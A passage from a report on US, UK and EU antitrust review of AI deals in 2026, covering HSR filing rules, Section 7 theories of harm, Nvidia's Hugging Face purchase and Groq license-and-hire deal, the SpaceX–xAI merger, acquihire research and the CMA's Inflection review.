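A startup with a dozen researchers and almost no revenue or assets could therefore sell itself for $400 million without a filing. But a startup worth that much has often raised enough cash to meet the asset test for filing.

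The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers purchases of voting shares, assets and interests in unincorporated businesses. As Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* explains, a nonexclusive license combined with job offers often involves none of these, so many license-and-hire deals need no filing.

The filing fee ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million, which is small next to the price of a large deal. The top fee applies to deals of $5.869 billion or more, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*.

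### From filing to lawsuit

In most cases, the parties must wait 30 days after filing before closing, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. The two agencies decide which of them will review the deal. If that agency has no concerns, it can end the wait early or let it run out.

If the reviewing agency has concerns, it can issue a "second request", a demand for internal documents, data and answers to detailed questions. The parties then cannot close until 30 days after both have complied. Complying often takes many months, and some companies abandon the deal at this stage because their financing runs out or they are unwilling to wait any longer.

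The agency can then clear the deal, negotiate a remedy or sue. A structural remedy makes the parties sell part of the business, usually to a competitor. A behavioral remedy lets them keep everything but restricts what they do with it, for example by requiring them to continue supplying rivals. To block a merger, either agency has to persuade a federal judge to stop the closing, unlike the president, who can block a deal without going to court after a CFIUS review.

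Merger review also has no equivalent of CFIUS's safe harbor, so the agencies can challenge a deal years after allowing it. Such cases are hard to win. The FTC sued over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp long after both had closed, and lost at trial in November 2025 because the judge counted TikTok and YouTube among Meta's competitors. Goodwin notes that the FTC appealed in January 2026.

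### What Section 7 forbids

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that "may" substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" means that the government has to show only a reasonable probability of harm and can act before it happens. The government must also identify the market in which the harm would occur. AI acquisitions could cause at least three kinds of harm.

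The simplest harm from a merger is the loss of a rival. Suppose five developers hold 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the market for one kind of AI model. Antitrust officials measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the results, which here gives 2,458. If the two smallest developers merged, the total would rise by 192, to 2,650. The agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800, so the companies would have to rebut that presumption, perhaps by arguing that together they could challenge the leader.

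These calculations depend heavily on how officials define the market, which is unusually difficult in AI. Market shares can change within months, and it is debatable whether a free model that anyone can download competes with a paid one. In February 2026, the Justice Department cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photo companies, without conditions. According to Goodwin, the department saw AI image generators as a real and growing source of competition. British officials cleared the same merger only on the condition that Shutterstock's editorial business be sold.

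A merger can also remove a future rival. A large company might buy a startup that would otherwise have grown into a competitor, or buy its way into a market instead of entering it with its own product. The FTC alleged the second kind of harm in 2022, when it tried to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual reality fitness app. The judge accepted the theory but found too little evidence that Meta would have built its own app. A similar case in AI would require evidence about products that do not exist yet, in a field where company plans change often.

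The third kind of harm arises when a merger gives the buyer control of an input that rivals need. In December 2021, the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, which licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. The FTC argued that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those competitors back and could see confidential information they had shared with Arm. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. In cases like this, the government has to show that the buyer would have both the ability and the incentive to hurt rivals.

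The buyer's nationality is irrelevant under Section 7. The buyer's safety record would matter only if customers chose between developers on safety and the merger would weaken that competition, which is unlikely. The buyer's intentions matter only as evidence about competition, so an email about shutting down a rival's product could decide a case, while a plan to stop testing models for dangerous capabilities would have no bearing on it.

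The test could even count against a merger that made AI safer. If two leading developers merged so that they could stop racing each other to release new models, the government would object because the merger ended that race.

### The state of enforcement in 2026

In a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, a federal court in Texas struck down the expanded HSR form on February 12, 2026, after the agencies had used it for only a year. Whiteford's *Amid the FTC’s Normal Annual HSR Act Updating, Federal Court Throws Out* (2026) reports that the court found the rule "arbitrary and capricious" and held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not justified the extra work for companies. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and by March companies were using the old form again.

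The expanded form had required the parties to describe their overlapping products and any supply relationships between them. Supply relationships matter a lot in AI, where the same few companies sell each other chips, computing power and models. Officials can still ask about them but now have to find out more for themselves in the first 30 days. The change may not last, since the FTC considers the old form inadequate and has asked for comments on what to restore. Colorado and Washington also require by law that companies send the state a copy of certain filings.

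Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, announced her departure on the day of the Texas ruling, after less than a year in the job. Goodwin mentions reports of friction between the division and the rest of the administration over particular cases. It advises companies with politically prominent deals to assume that people outside the agencies may influence the outcome, which would apply to Nvidia, whose deals are among the most prominent.

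The agencies have also resumed negotiating remedies, which the Biden administration had largely stopped doing. When Boeing bought its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, for example, it had to sell part of Spirit and promise to keep supplying Boeing's rivals. Most large technology deals have gone through without remedies. Palo Alto Networks completed its roughly $25 billion purchase of the security company CyberArk in February without a US challenge. Goodwin finds that big AI and technology deals aimed at securing inputs, infrastructure, distribution or data have faced limited in-depth review and no enforcement.

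### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face matters because it connects the people who make open models with the people who use them, though it is not a frontier AI developer itself. NVIDIA says in its announcement that the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The price is $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of that goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retention stock awards for employees who join NVIDIA, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*.

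Some of the purchase price will go to Nvidia's competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round. Nvidia was also an investor. Hugging Face reportedly turned down another $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because the founders did not want it to become their largest minority shareholder (Nusca, *It’s official*, 2026).

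Nvidia's and Hugging Face's products overlap little, so the most plausible concern is that Nvidia would control an input others need. Developers of open models need a way to reach users, and makers of rival chips need those models to run well on their hardware. Nvidia could rank models built for its own chips higher in search results, make its chips the default option or be slow to fix problems on AMD's. It would also learn early which models and datasets were becoming popular, a Forrester analyst told Axios (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*).

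Nvidia has a reason to favor its own chips on Hugging Face, since it makes most of its money from chips and some of its biggest customers are designing their own. But it also has reasons to stay neutral. Developers chose Hugging Face partly because it worked with everyone's hardware, and they could upload their models elsewhere. Nvidia might also gain more from a large supply of free models, which would create many new chip buyers, than from favoritism that annoys the people who make them. It therefore seems unlikely to exclude rivals openly. Subtle favoritism is more plausible, and it would be much harder to prove in court before it happened.

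Nvidia has tried to answer these concerns in advance. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, support rival chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) compares these promises with the company's securities filing. In the filing, Nvidia says the platform will stay open, users can keep uploading and downloading what they choose, and Nvidia will support other chipmakers. The promise not to require Nvidia hardware appears only in Huang's announcement.

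Even if Nvidia kept all of these promises, it could still raise prices or favor its own products in small ways. Meta, for comparison, first banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service, then let them back in for a fee. The European Commission provisionally found that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and in June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access.

Reuters reported on October 28, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the company to hurt competitors (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*).

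These questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also looking at Nvidia's purchases of the software companies Run:ai and SchedMD, and its licensing deal with the chip designer Groq. They want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors.

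SchedMD may be the most revealing of these for the Hugging Face deal. It makes widely used open-source software that schedules work on supercomputers, and Nvidia promised to keep it open when it bought the company in 2025. Officials can check whether Nvidia has favored its own chips since then. If it has, its promises about Hugging Face will be much less credible.

*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that neither a second request nor a lawsuit was public as of October 29. This is weak evidence that neither existed, because the agencies keep merger filings confidential and companies do not always announce a second request. From the start, Nvidia expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, four to ten months after signing, which suggests its lawyers had allowed for more than a 30-day wait.

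Clearance is probably the most likely outcome, with or without a settlement that makes Nvidia's promises binding. The agencies are willing to negotiate such terms again, and Nvidia has already offered them publicly. Officials would still need to watch for subtle favoritism, which is hard to define in a legal document.

A settlement could also affect safety. Whoever owns Hugging Face decides whether to remove a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. If a court order guaranteed that users could upload and download whatever they chose, the owner might find it harder to remove one. An exception for dangerous models would solve this, but antitrust lawyers would have to think to include it, and rivals might fear that Nvidia would abuse it.

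A European review is less certain. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the pledge will be the central issue in both the US and EU reviews, but no EU filing or decision appears to be public. The European Commission's jurisdiction normally depends on the companies' sales, and Hugging Face gives away much of what it offers. If its European sales are too low, a member state might have to refer the deal to the Commission, as Italy did with Run:ai. Nvidia has challenged that referral in court. The Commission's draft merger guidelines would make it easier to object to a deal that strengthens a dominant company.

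Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him on November 23, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). He returned to work on December 1. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the changes had not derailed the deal. As of December 4, the companies still planned to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators allowed it. But for almost three weeks, the person who had promised not to require Nvidia hardware no longer ran the company, whereas a binding settlement would apply no matter who was in charge.

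### SpaceX and xAI

The merger of SpaceX and xAI was almost a hundred times larger, and it put a frontier AI developer inside another company. Elon Musk announced on February 2, 2026, that it was already complete. It combined rockets, satellites, the social network X and the Grok chatbot (Berg 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Philyaw and Curriden 2026, *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*).

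There is no public sign that either antitrust agency reviewed the merger before it closed. Patel, a lawyer, suggests that it may not have needed a filing. The HSR rules treat a person and the companies that person controls as a single "person" and exempt deals between companies under the same control. For a corporation, the exemption generally requires the person to hold at least half of the votes. If Musk held that much of both companies, the exemption would cover the merger.

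Official records support half of this explanation, that Musk controls SpaceX. In March 2026, the FTC published notices clearing purchases of SpaceX shares by Tesla and two venture funds. Analytics Insight's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* reports that the notices name Musk as the seller. Such notices normally name whoever ultimately controls the company, so the FTC apparently regards Musk as controlling SpaceX. The notices do not show that he held half of xAI's votes. The companies could also have filed confidentially and waited out the 30 days, but the exemption seems more likely.

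Musk's deals with outsiders went through review. Tesla had to file to buy its minority stake in SpaceX, and in June the FTC gave early clearance to Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, a networking startup (PYMNTS's *FTC Clears Elon Musk’s Acquisition of AI Networking Startup Mesh* (2026)). The agency examined these two much smaller deals but probably not the one that transferred a frontier developer.

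The merger might well have passed anyway. SpaceX launches rockets and sells internet access, while xAI trains models, so customers did not lose a choice between them. Musk already controlled SpaceX and ran xAI, so the two companies had little reason to compete. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) suggests that SpaceX's money could also help xAI catch up with those two rivals, and strengthening a challenger generally counts in a merger's favor under antitrust law.

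Before the merger, xAI was a separate company whose lenders and shareholders could judge it on its own results. Afterward, one board oversaw a frontier model, a large social network and the world's busiest rocket business, and rocket profits could fund model training that outside investors might have declined to fund. Grok had also made headlines for antisemitic replies and sexualized images. None of this would have counted under Section 7 unless it harmed competition in some market.

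JD Supra's *Jane Stop This Crazy Thing* disagrees and calls an antitrust investigation "a must". It argues that SpaceX was the only company with its own rockets, a working satellite network and in-house AI models, just as a market for orbital data centers was forming. SpaceX could refuse to launch competitors' data centers, or charge them more than it charged itself. The FTC made the same kind of argument about Nvidia and Arm. The argument was weaker here because hardly anyone was buying computing power in space, whereas chipmakers already depended on Arm's designs. If that market for computing in space becomes important, the agencies could still sue, since the merger has no safe harbor. They would then have to separate companies that had shared staff, money and technology for years.

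## License-and-hire deals under US merger law

License-and-hire deals usually need no filing because the buyer acquires nothing the HSR Act covers, whereas SpaceX and xAI probably did not have to file because Elon Musk controlled both. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $17 billion to license technology from Groq, a chip designer, and hired its founder and other staff. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose that structure to escape review.

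### Why a license and job offers need no filing

A startup that licenses its technology and loses its staff sells no stake in itself. The deal therefore needs a filing only if the license or the team counts as an asset under the HSR rules that Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues (2026) summarize.

FTC staff treat a license as an asset purchase if it is exclusive even against the owner, so that only the buyer can make, use and sell the product. If a developer gave Google the sole right to use its model weights and promised to stop using them itself, Google would have to file for merger review, provided the deal was large enough. In 2013, the FTC wrote a broader rule for drug companies, but there is no similar rule for AI. Drug companies have to file when a license transfers all commercially significant rights to a patent, even if the seller keeps manufacturing the drug.

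A nonexclusive license generally does not count as an acquisition that must be reported, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Job offers don't count either, because a company does not own its employees. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes officials' suspicion that companies choose hiring and nonexclusive licenses over a traditional purchase to avoid having to file.

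A buyer that also takes $200 million worth of equipment, customer contracts, datasets or other assets might have to file for that part of the deal. Nvidia seems to have described its Groq deal with this in mind. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company bought no customer contracts, existing products or equity.

This approach is weak because it considers the license and the hiring separately, when each affects the other's value. Other companies can still license Groq's chip designs, but the designs are worth much less to them if the engineers who would have improved them work for Nvidia. A nonexclusive license can therefore be close to exclusive in practice.

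### The rule against avoiding a filing

The FTC anticipated that companies would try to structure deals to avoid the HSR Act. Section 801.90 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), covers any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation" to comply. Officials must disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

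The regulation gives the example of two companies that want to form a joint venture large enough to require a filing. One company creates a subsidiary with almost no assets and sells half of it to the other for $1,500, a sale too small to report. Both companies then put the money they had planned for the joint venture into the subsidiary. They would still have to file, despite the small initial sale.

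To use this rule against a license-and-hire deal, the government would first have to prove that the companies intended to avoid a filing. As with the similar CFIUS rule, companies could point to other motives, such as speed or avoiding the liabilities and unwanted assets that a panelist mentions in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*. But much of the time saved is the HSR waiting period, so the desire for speed overlaps with the desire to avoid a filing. The rule's wording leaves open whether avoiding a filing must be the only purpose or just one of several.

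The government would also have to show that the deal was, in substance, one that needed a filing, which may be harder. The companies in the joint venture example ended up with exactly what a reportable deal would have given them, but Nvidia did not end up owning Groq, which kept its patents and its cloud service. The government would have to argue that a team and a license to its work together form a business and so count as assets, even though neither would on its own. CFIUS would face much the same problem with a foreign buyer. No court appears to have decided the question for a license-and-hire deal.

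Past avoidance cases offer limited help with license-and-hire deals. In 1996, for example, Sara Lee paid $3.1 million to settle claims that it had split a purchase of shoe-care brands to stay below the filing threshold, but nobody doubted that it had bought the brands.

### Challenging a deal that needed no filing

The government can also investigate deals and challenge their effect on competition even when the HSR Act does not cover them, according to a client alert on Mondaq.

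Section 7 of the Clayton Act has a similar gap because it applies only to purchases of stock or assets. A nonexclusive license does not transfer control of a company, but this is less of a problem for enforcers than The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests. Section 7 covers the purchase of "any part" of a company's assets, so the government would not need to show that Nvidia controls Groq.

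Courts have also interpreted "assets" broadly. In 1960, a federal court in New York held that Columbia Pictures had acquired assets when it took a license to distribute Universal's old films to television stations. That license was exclusive, so Nvidia could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to its non-exclusive one, but the court's reasoning would make it difficult to claim that taking a license never counts as acquiring assets.

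The Sherman Act, the older of the two main antitrust statutes, bans monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it can apply without a purchase. Hiring a competitor's employees is normally legal under the Act. In *Universal Analytics* (1990), a federal appeals court accepted that hiring could be unlawful if a company took talent to deny it to a competitor and not to use it, but the defendant won because it had given the employees real work. Nvidia would probably win on that point too, because it has already announced a product that uses Groq's technology.

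### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Nvidia dominates the market for chips that train models, but the market for inference chips is more competitive. Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient at running language models than the kind Nvidia makes.

On December 24, 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia along with other employees, whose number Nvidia has not disclosed.

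Press reports and senators put the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $20 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) traces that figure to Alex Davis, who runs an investment firm with a stake in Groq and gave the figure to CNBC. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026) shows that it still owed $3.96 billion of the second payment on April 26, 2026.

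The $17 billion figure comes from Nvidia's accounts, so it is the better figure for what Nvidia paid Groq. Nobody has publicly explained the difference, but it may be stock and pay that Nvidia promised its new employees. Accountants normally record such compensation as employees earn it, not as part of a purchase price.

In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85 percent of the total, as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of identifiable assets. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology.

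American companies record goodwill only when they acquire a business, so Nvidia treated the deal as an acquisition for accounting purposes. That does not settle the antitrust question, because accountants and antitrust officials define acquisitions differently. But if Nvidia argued in court that it had only taken a license and made job offers, it would have to explain why most of the money went to something else.

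### What is left of Groq

Groq named its finance chief, Simon Edwards, as chief executive and continued to run its cloud service. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Licenses Groq AI Inference Technology in $20B Deal* explains that Groq can sell its own hardware and pursue customers. Groq has also been raising $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web, and investors would be unlikely to consider funding a company with no real business left.

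But it is much less clear that Groq can still compete with Nvidia, because it lost its founder and senior engineers, and chip designs age quickly. On the day of the announcement, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon wrote to clients that the deal's structure might "keep the fiction of competition alive", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

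Some evidence suggests that customers have already lost an option. OpenAI was reportedly discussing Groq's chips as a more efficient alternative to Nvidia's for some inference work, and the talks ended after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to take three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cite these events in a March 19 letter to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The talks could have failed without the deal, but this is the type of evidence a Section 7 case would need.

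The two senators, both Democrats, also write that Nvidia obtained "all of Groq's assets", quoting a news report. Nvidia's annual report contradicts this, at least for customer contracts and products. The senators argue more persuasively that Groq's technology will now improve mainly inside Nvidia, which makes a license from Groq less valuable to anyone else. They asked Huang to say by April 3 whether Nvidia had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny and what share of Groq's workforce it had hired. No reply appears to be public.

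### The Justice Department's inquiry

The New York Times reported the Justice Department's investigation on September 9, 2026, citing two people familiar with it. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department began looking into the deal soon after it was announced and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek a fine but, according to the report, is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. The legal note in Nvidia's spring quarterly filing mentions government inquiries in general but not this one.

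Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story an example of "the American system working as designed" that rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. That may fairly describe the outcome for Groq's founders and investors, but it does not explain why Nvidia took a license and hired people when it could have bought the company.

The department's wider investigation of Nvidia also covers how it sells Groq's processors alongside its own chips. If Nvidia did tie the products together, the government could challenge the practice under the Sherman Act, even if the original deal didn't need a filing and the government lost the argument over the license. As of early December, no lawsuit or settlement over Groq appears to be public.

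Unwinding the deal would be very difficult, so the government's only realistic chance to keep the companies apart was before the engineers moved. A court could cancel the license, but it could not order Ross and the other engineers to return to Groq. On March 16, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor based on Groq's technology, according to Warren and Blumenthal.

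### The maximum fine

A court can fine a company up to $53,088 for each day it violates the HSR Act. The New York Times report came 259 days after the Groq deal's announcement. If the deal closed on the day of the announcement, the maximum fine by then would have been 259 × $53,088, or about $13.7 million. That is 0.08 percent of $17 billion and about equal to Nvidia's average hourly profit in the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026.

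The closing date is uncertain, but Nvidia had made the first payment by January 25. If the deal closed that day, Nvidia's maximum fine as of September 9 was about $12 million. The maximum keeps growing and could have reached $18.4 million by December 5. Groq could also be fined, because both sides of a reportable deal have to file.

These amounts are large for HSR cases. The $11 million that the investment firm ValueAct paid in 2016 for failing to file was a record at the time. But they are too small to discourage a company from doing a deal worth billions. If Nvidia had expected a full review to take a year and possibly end in a lawsuit, paying the fine would have been much cheaper.

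If a company fails to make a required merger filing, a court can fine it, order it to file late, extend the waiting period and grant other relief. In principle, a judge could stop Nvidia from using the license or hiring more of Groq's staff until a review was over. Such an order would be a much stronger deterrent than the daily fine, particularly if officials asked for it within weeks of a deal.

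### Other license-and-hire deals

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection made license-and-hire deals well known, and other large technology companies soon copied the structure. A February 2026 letter from three U.S. senators to the two antitrust agencies lists several of the deals in the table below. The price for Character.AI, a chatbot developer, comes from Consilium Law. Amazon did not announce a price for Covariant, which makes AI for robots, but a whistleblower reportedly put the price at about $400 million.

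| Startup and buyer | Date | Reported value | Staff who moved | Known result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | Not disclosed | Co-founders and other staff | Informal FTC inquiry in July 2024; no public action |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Co-founders and some researchers | Justice Department investigation reported in May 2025; no public action |
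| Covariant, Amazon | August 2024 | About $400 million | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | No public action |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, another co-founder and research staff | No public action |
| Enfabrica, Nvidia | September 2025 | More than $900 million | Chief executive and other staff | No public action |
| Poolside, Nvidia | By September 2026 | $6 billion | 109 people | No public action |

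All five values in the table are far above the threshold at which an ordinary purchase would normally need a filing. None of the six deals has led to a known fine or lawsuit over its structure. Investigations can take years, and the agencies often close them without an announcement, so some of the companies may still be under scrutiny.

The startups left behind have had different fates. Cognition, a competitor, bought the rest of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant, within days. A sale like this supports the companies' argument that something of value remained, but it does not show that the startup could have kept competing on its own.

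The Poolside deal is the most relevant to who controls advanced AI. Poolside trains its own models for writing software, and Nvidia paid to license the "model factory" Poolside uses to build them. The license and 109 staff gave Nvidia much of what it would need to train similar models. A less responsible American company that made the same deal with a leading developer could acquire the ability to build dangerous models without notifying either antitrust agency.

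### What officials say

The heads of the FTC began warning companies about these deals in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that the agency can examine such deals even if the companies made no merger filing, and warned against "creative deal structures". The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson confirmed in a television interview that the agency was checking whether the deals were "an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026).

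Ferguson did not say that all license-and-hire deals are illegal. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* reports that he sees no single rule for when hiring a team becomes a purchase of assets, and that he doubted formal rulemaking was the best solution. He has also suggested that companies no longer need these workarounds, because the current FTC treats ordinary acquisitions more favorably than the Biden administration did.

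Nvidia's decision to buy Hugging Face outright in September 2026 does little to support him, because Hugging Face is valuable for its website and its millions of users, which Nvidia could not have obtained by hiring the staff. Nvidia used the license-and-hire structure again for Poolside, whose value was mostly in its people and methods.

Meador's main concern is what happens to the staff. Torys reports that he worries companies may hire scarce experts mostly to keep them away from competitors. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has called the deals a "red flag".

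FTC staff have gone further than Ferguson. On March 19, an FTC official warned that failing to file for a high-value mass hiring could violate both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). If the government could prove that about a particular deal, it would satisfy the purpose part of the avoidance rule, but it would still have to show that the deal was reportable in substance.

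The U.S. Senate letter calls the deals "de facto mergers" and urges the agencies to block or reverse any that break the law. The senators rely on the same avoidance rule and want the agencies to use their existing powers. The letter does not propose a new filing requirement.

### The case for the structure

Defenders of license-and-hire deals reasonably argue that engineers should be free to leave a startup, and that a review that delayed job offers for months could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so it would be odd if federal merger law had that effect.

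The payments also help investors. Some of Inflection's backers were due to get back one and a half times their investment, more than many startups return. If founders and investors think they can sell in some form, more people may start companies, including competitors to Nvidia.

A rule that covered only deals combining a license with mass hiring would avoid most of the harm to workers. It would not affect an engineer who changes jobs alone or a customer who licenses software. The agencies could require a filing only when a company pays a startup a large sum and hires most of its technical staff within a few months. Companies would try to stay just under any numerical limit, but a buyer that had to leave half of the engineers behind would get less from the deal, and the startup would have a better chance of surviving.

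The FTC can write such a rule without a new law if the Justice Department agrees. Its 2013 rule on drug licenses applied to a single industry, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015 after drug companies sued. The agencies would now have to do more to justify the rule's cost to companies because of the February 2026 ruling against the expanded HSR form.

No new guidance on license-and-hire deals appears to be public as of early December 2026. In March, the FTC (2026) and the Justice Department asked for comments on further changes to the merger notification form, including questions about foreign governments' involvement in deals. But a better form would help only with deals that companies already have to report.

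### Economic research on buying startups for their staff

Most of the research concerns ordinary purchases of startups, and some of it is purely theoretical, so it is more useful for identifying possible harms than for measuring the effects of deals like Nvidia's.

J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* has the best data on what happens to staff after a company buys their startup. It uses US Census records that match workers to employers to compare workers who joined a company when it bought their high-tech startup with the company's regular hires. About 33 percent of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. Acquired workers who seemed to prefer startups were the most likely to leave. Those who left were more likely to found new companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

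Kim's explanation is that most employees have no say in whether their company is sold. In a license-and-hire deal, each person accepts an offer, often with a lot of stock that they lose if they leave early, so fewer of them will probably quit. Still, his results suggest that some of the talent returns to the market. That is good for competition but less reassuring for safety, because people who leave take their knowledge of how to build advanced models to places that nobody has reviewed.

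Jean-Michel Benkert, Igor Letina and Shuo Liu study Meador's concern in *Startup Acquisitions: Acquihires and Talent Hoarding*, using a theoretical model and no data on actual deals. In the model, either of two competing companies can buy a startup in an unrelated market and put the startup's staff to work on its own products. Each company may want the team partly because its competitor would otherwise get it.

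This can waste talent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a team would produce $100 million of value at its startup but only $80 million at a large company, and that the large company would lose $40 million in sales if a rival hired the team. The large company would pay up to $120 million, $80 million for the team's work and $40 million to keep it from the rival. The startup's owners would sell for anything above $100 million, so the team would move to a company where it is less productive.

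In the model, this can leave consumers worse off and make the acquired workers' jobs less stable, even though the startup does not compete with the buyer. Groq did compete with Nvidia, so any hoarding effect would add to the ordinary harm from losing a rival.

Heski Bar-Isaac, Justin Johnson and Volker Nocke look at wages in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, which is also theoretical. Monopsony is the power of an employer that faces little competition for workers. If two companies need the same rare specialists, each has to match the other's offers. When one buys the other, that competition ends and the specialists may earn less. The buyer can profit from this even if the specialists would have been more productive at the startup it bought.

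License-and-hire deals could eventually lower AI researchers' pay, even though star researchers receive enormous pay packages. The people who move may do very well from the deal itself. Any loss would come later, when they or similar engineers look for another job and one fewer employer bids for them. Antitrust officials would need pay data from before and after several deals to test this.

The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019*, published in 2021, uses data that the agency ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to provide. The five companies made 616 acquisitions of more than $1 million that they did not report under the HSR Act, not counting patent purchases and the hiring of groups of employees. Of these deals, 94 were above the size threshold but, for other reasons, did not need a filing. More than three-quarters of the deals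 included noncompete clauses for founders and key employees.

The study shows that large technology companies routinely buy startups without a review, and that the terms commonly barred people from working for competitors. It does not show that the deals harmed competition, because the FTC counted them and described their terms but did not track later prices or products. It also ends before the first large AI license-and-hire deals. The FTC could use the power it used for this study to order companies to disclose the terms of those deals, how many people moved, how long they stayed and what the startups did next.

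## When hiring a team counts as a merger in Britain and the European Union

In its 2024 review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided that a nonexclusive license and a batch of job offers can amount to an acquisition. American officials have yet to establish this. The CMA gives its full reasoning in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

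### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly, emotionally intelligent companion. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, who turned out to be almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division, and Simonyan its chief scientist. The deal had five main parts:

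- job offers to Inflection's staff
- a nonexclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement
- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders took a payment and gave up any legal claims over the hiring
- a larger line of credit, with fewer restrictions on how Inflection could spend it
- transition services, under which some of the engineers who had moved to Microsoft would help Inflection for a time

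The CMA's published decision leaves out the prices. Microsoft told the CMA that it had never wanted to buy Inflection, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for the brand or users of Inflection's chatbot, Pi. That is believable, but it also means Microsoft could get what it wanted without a conventional purchase.

### Why the CMA called it a merger

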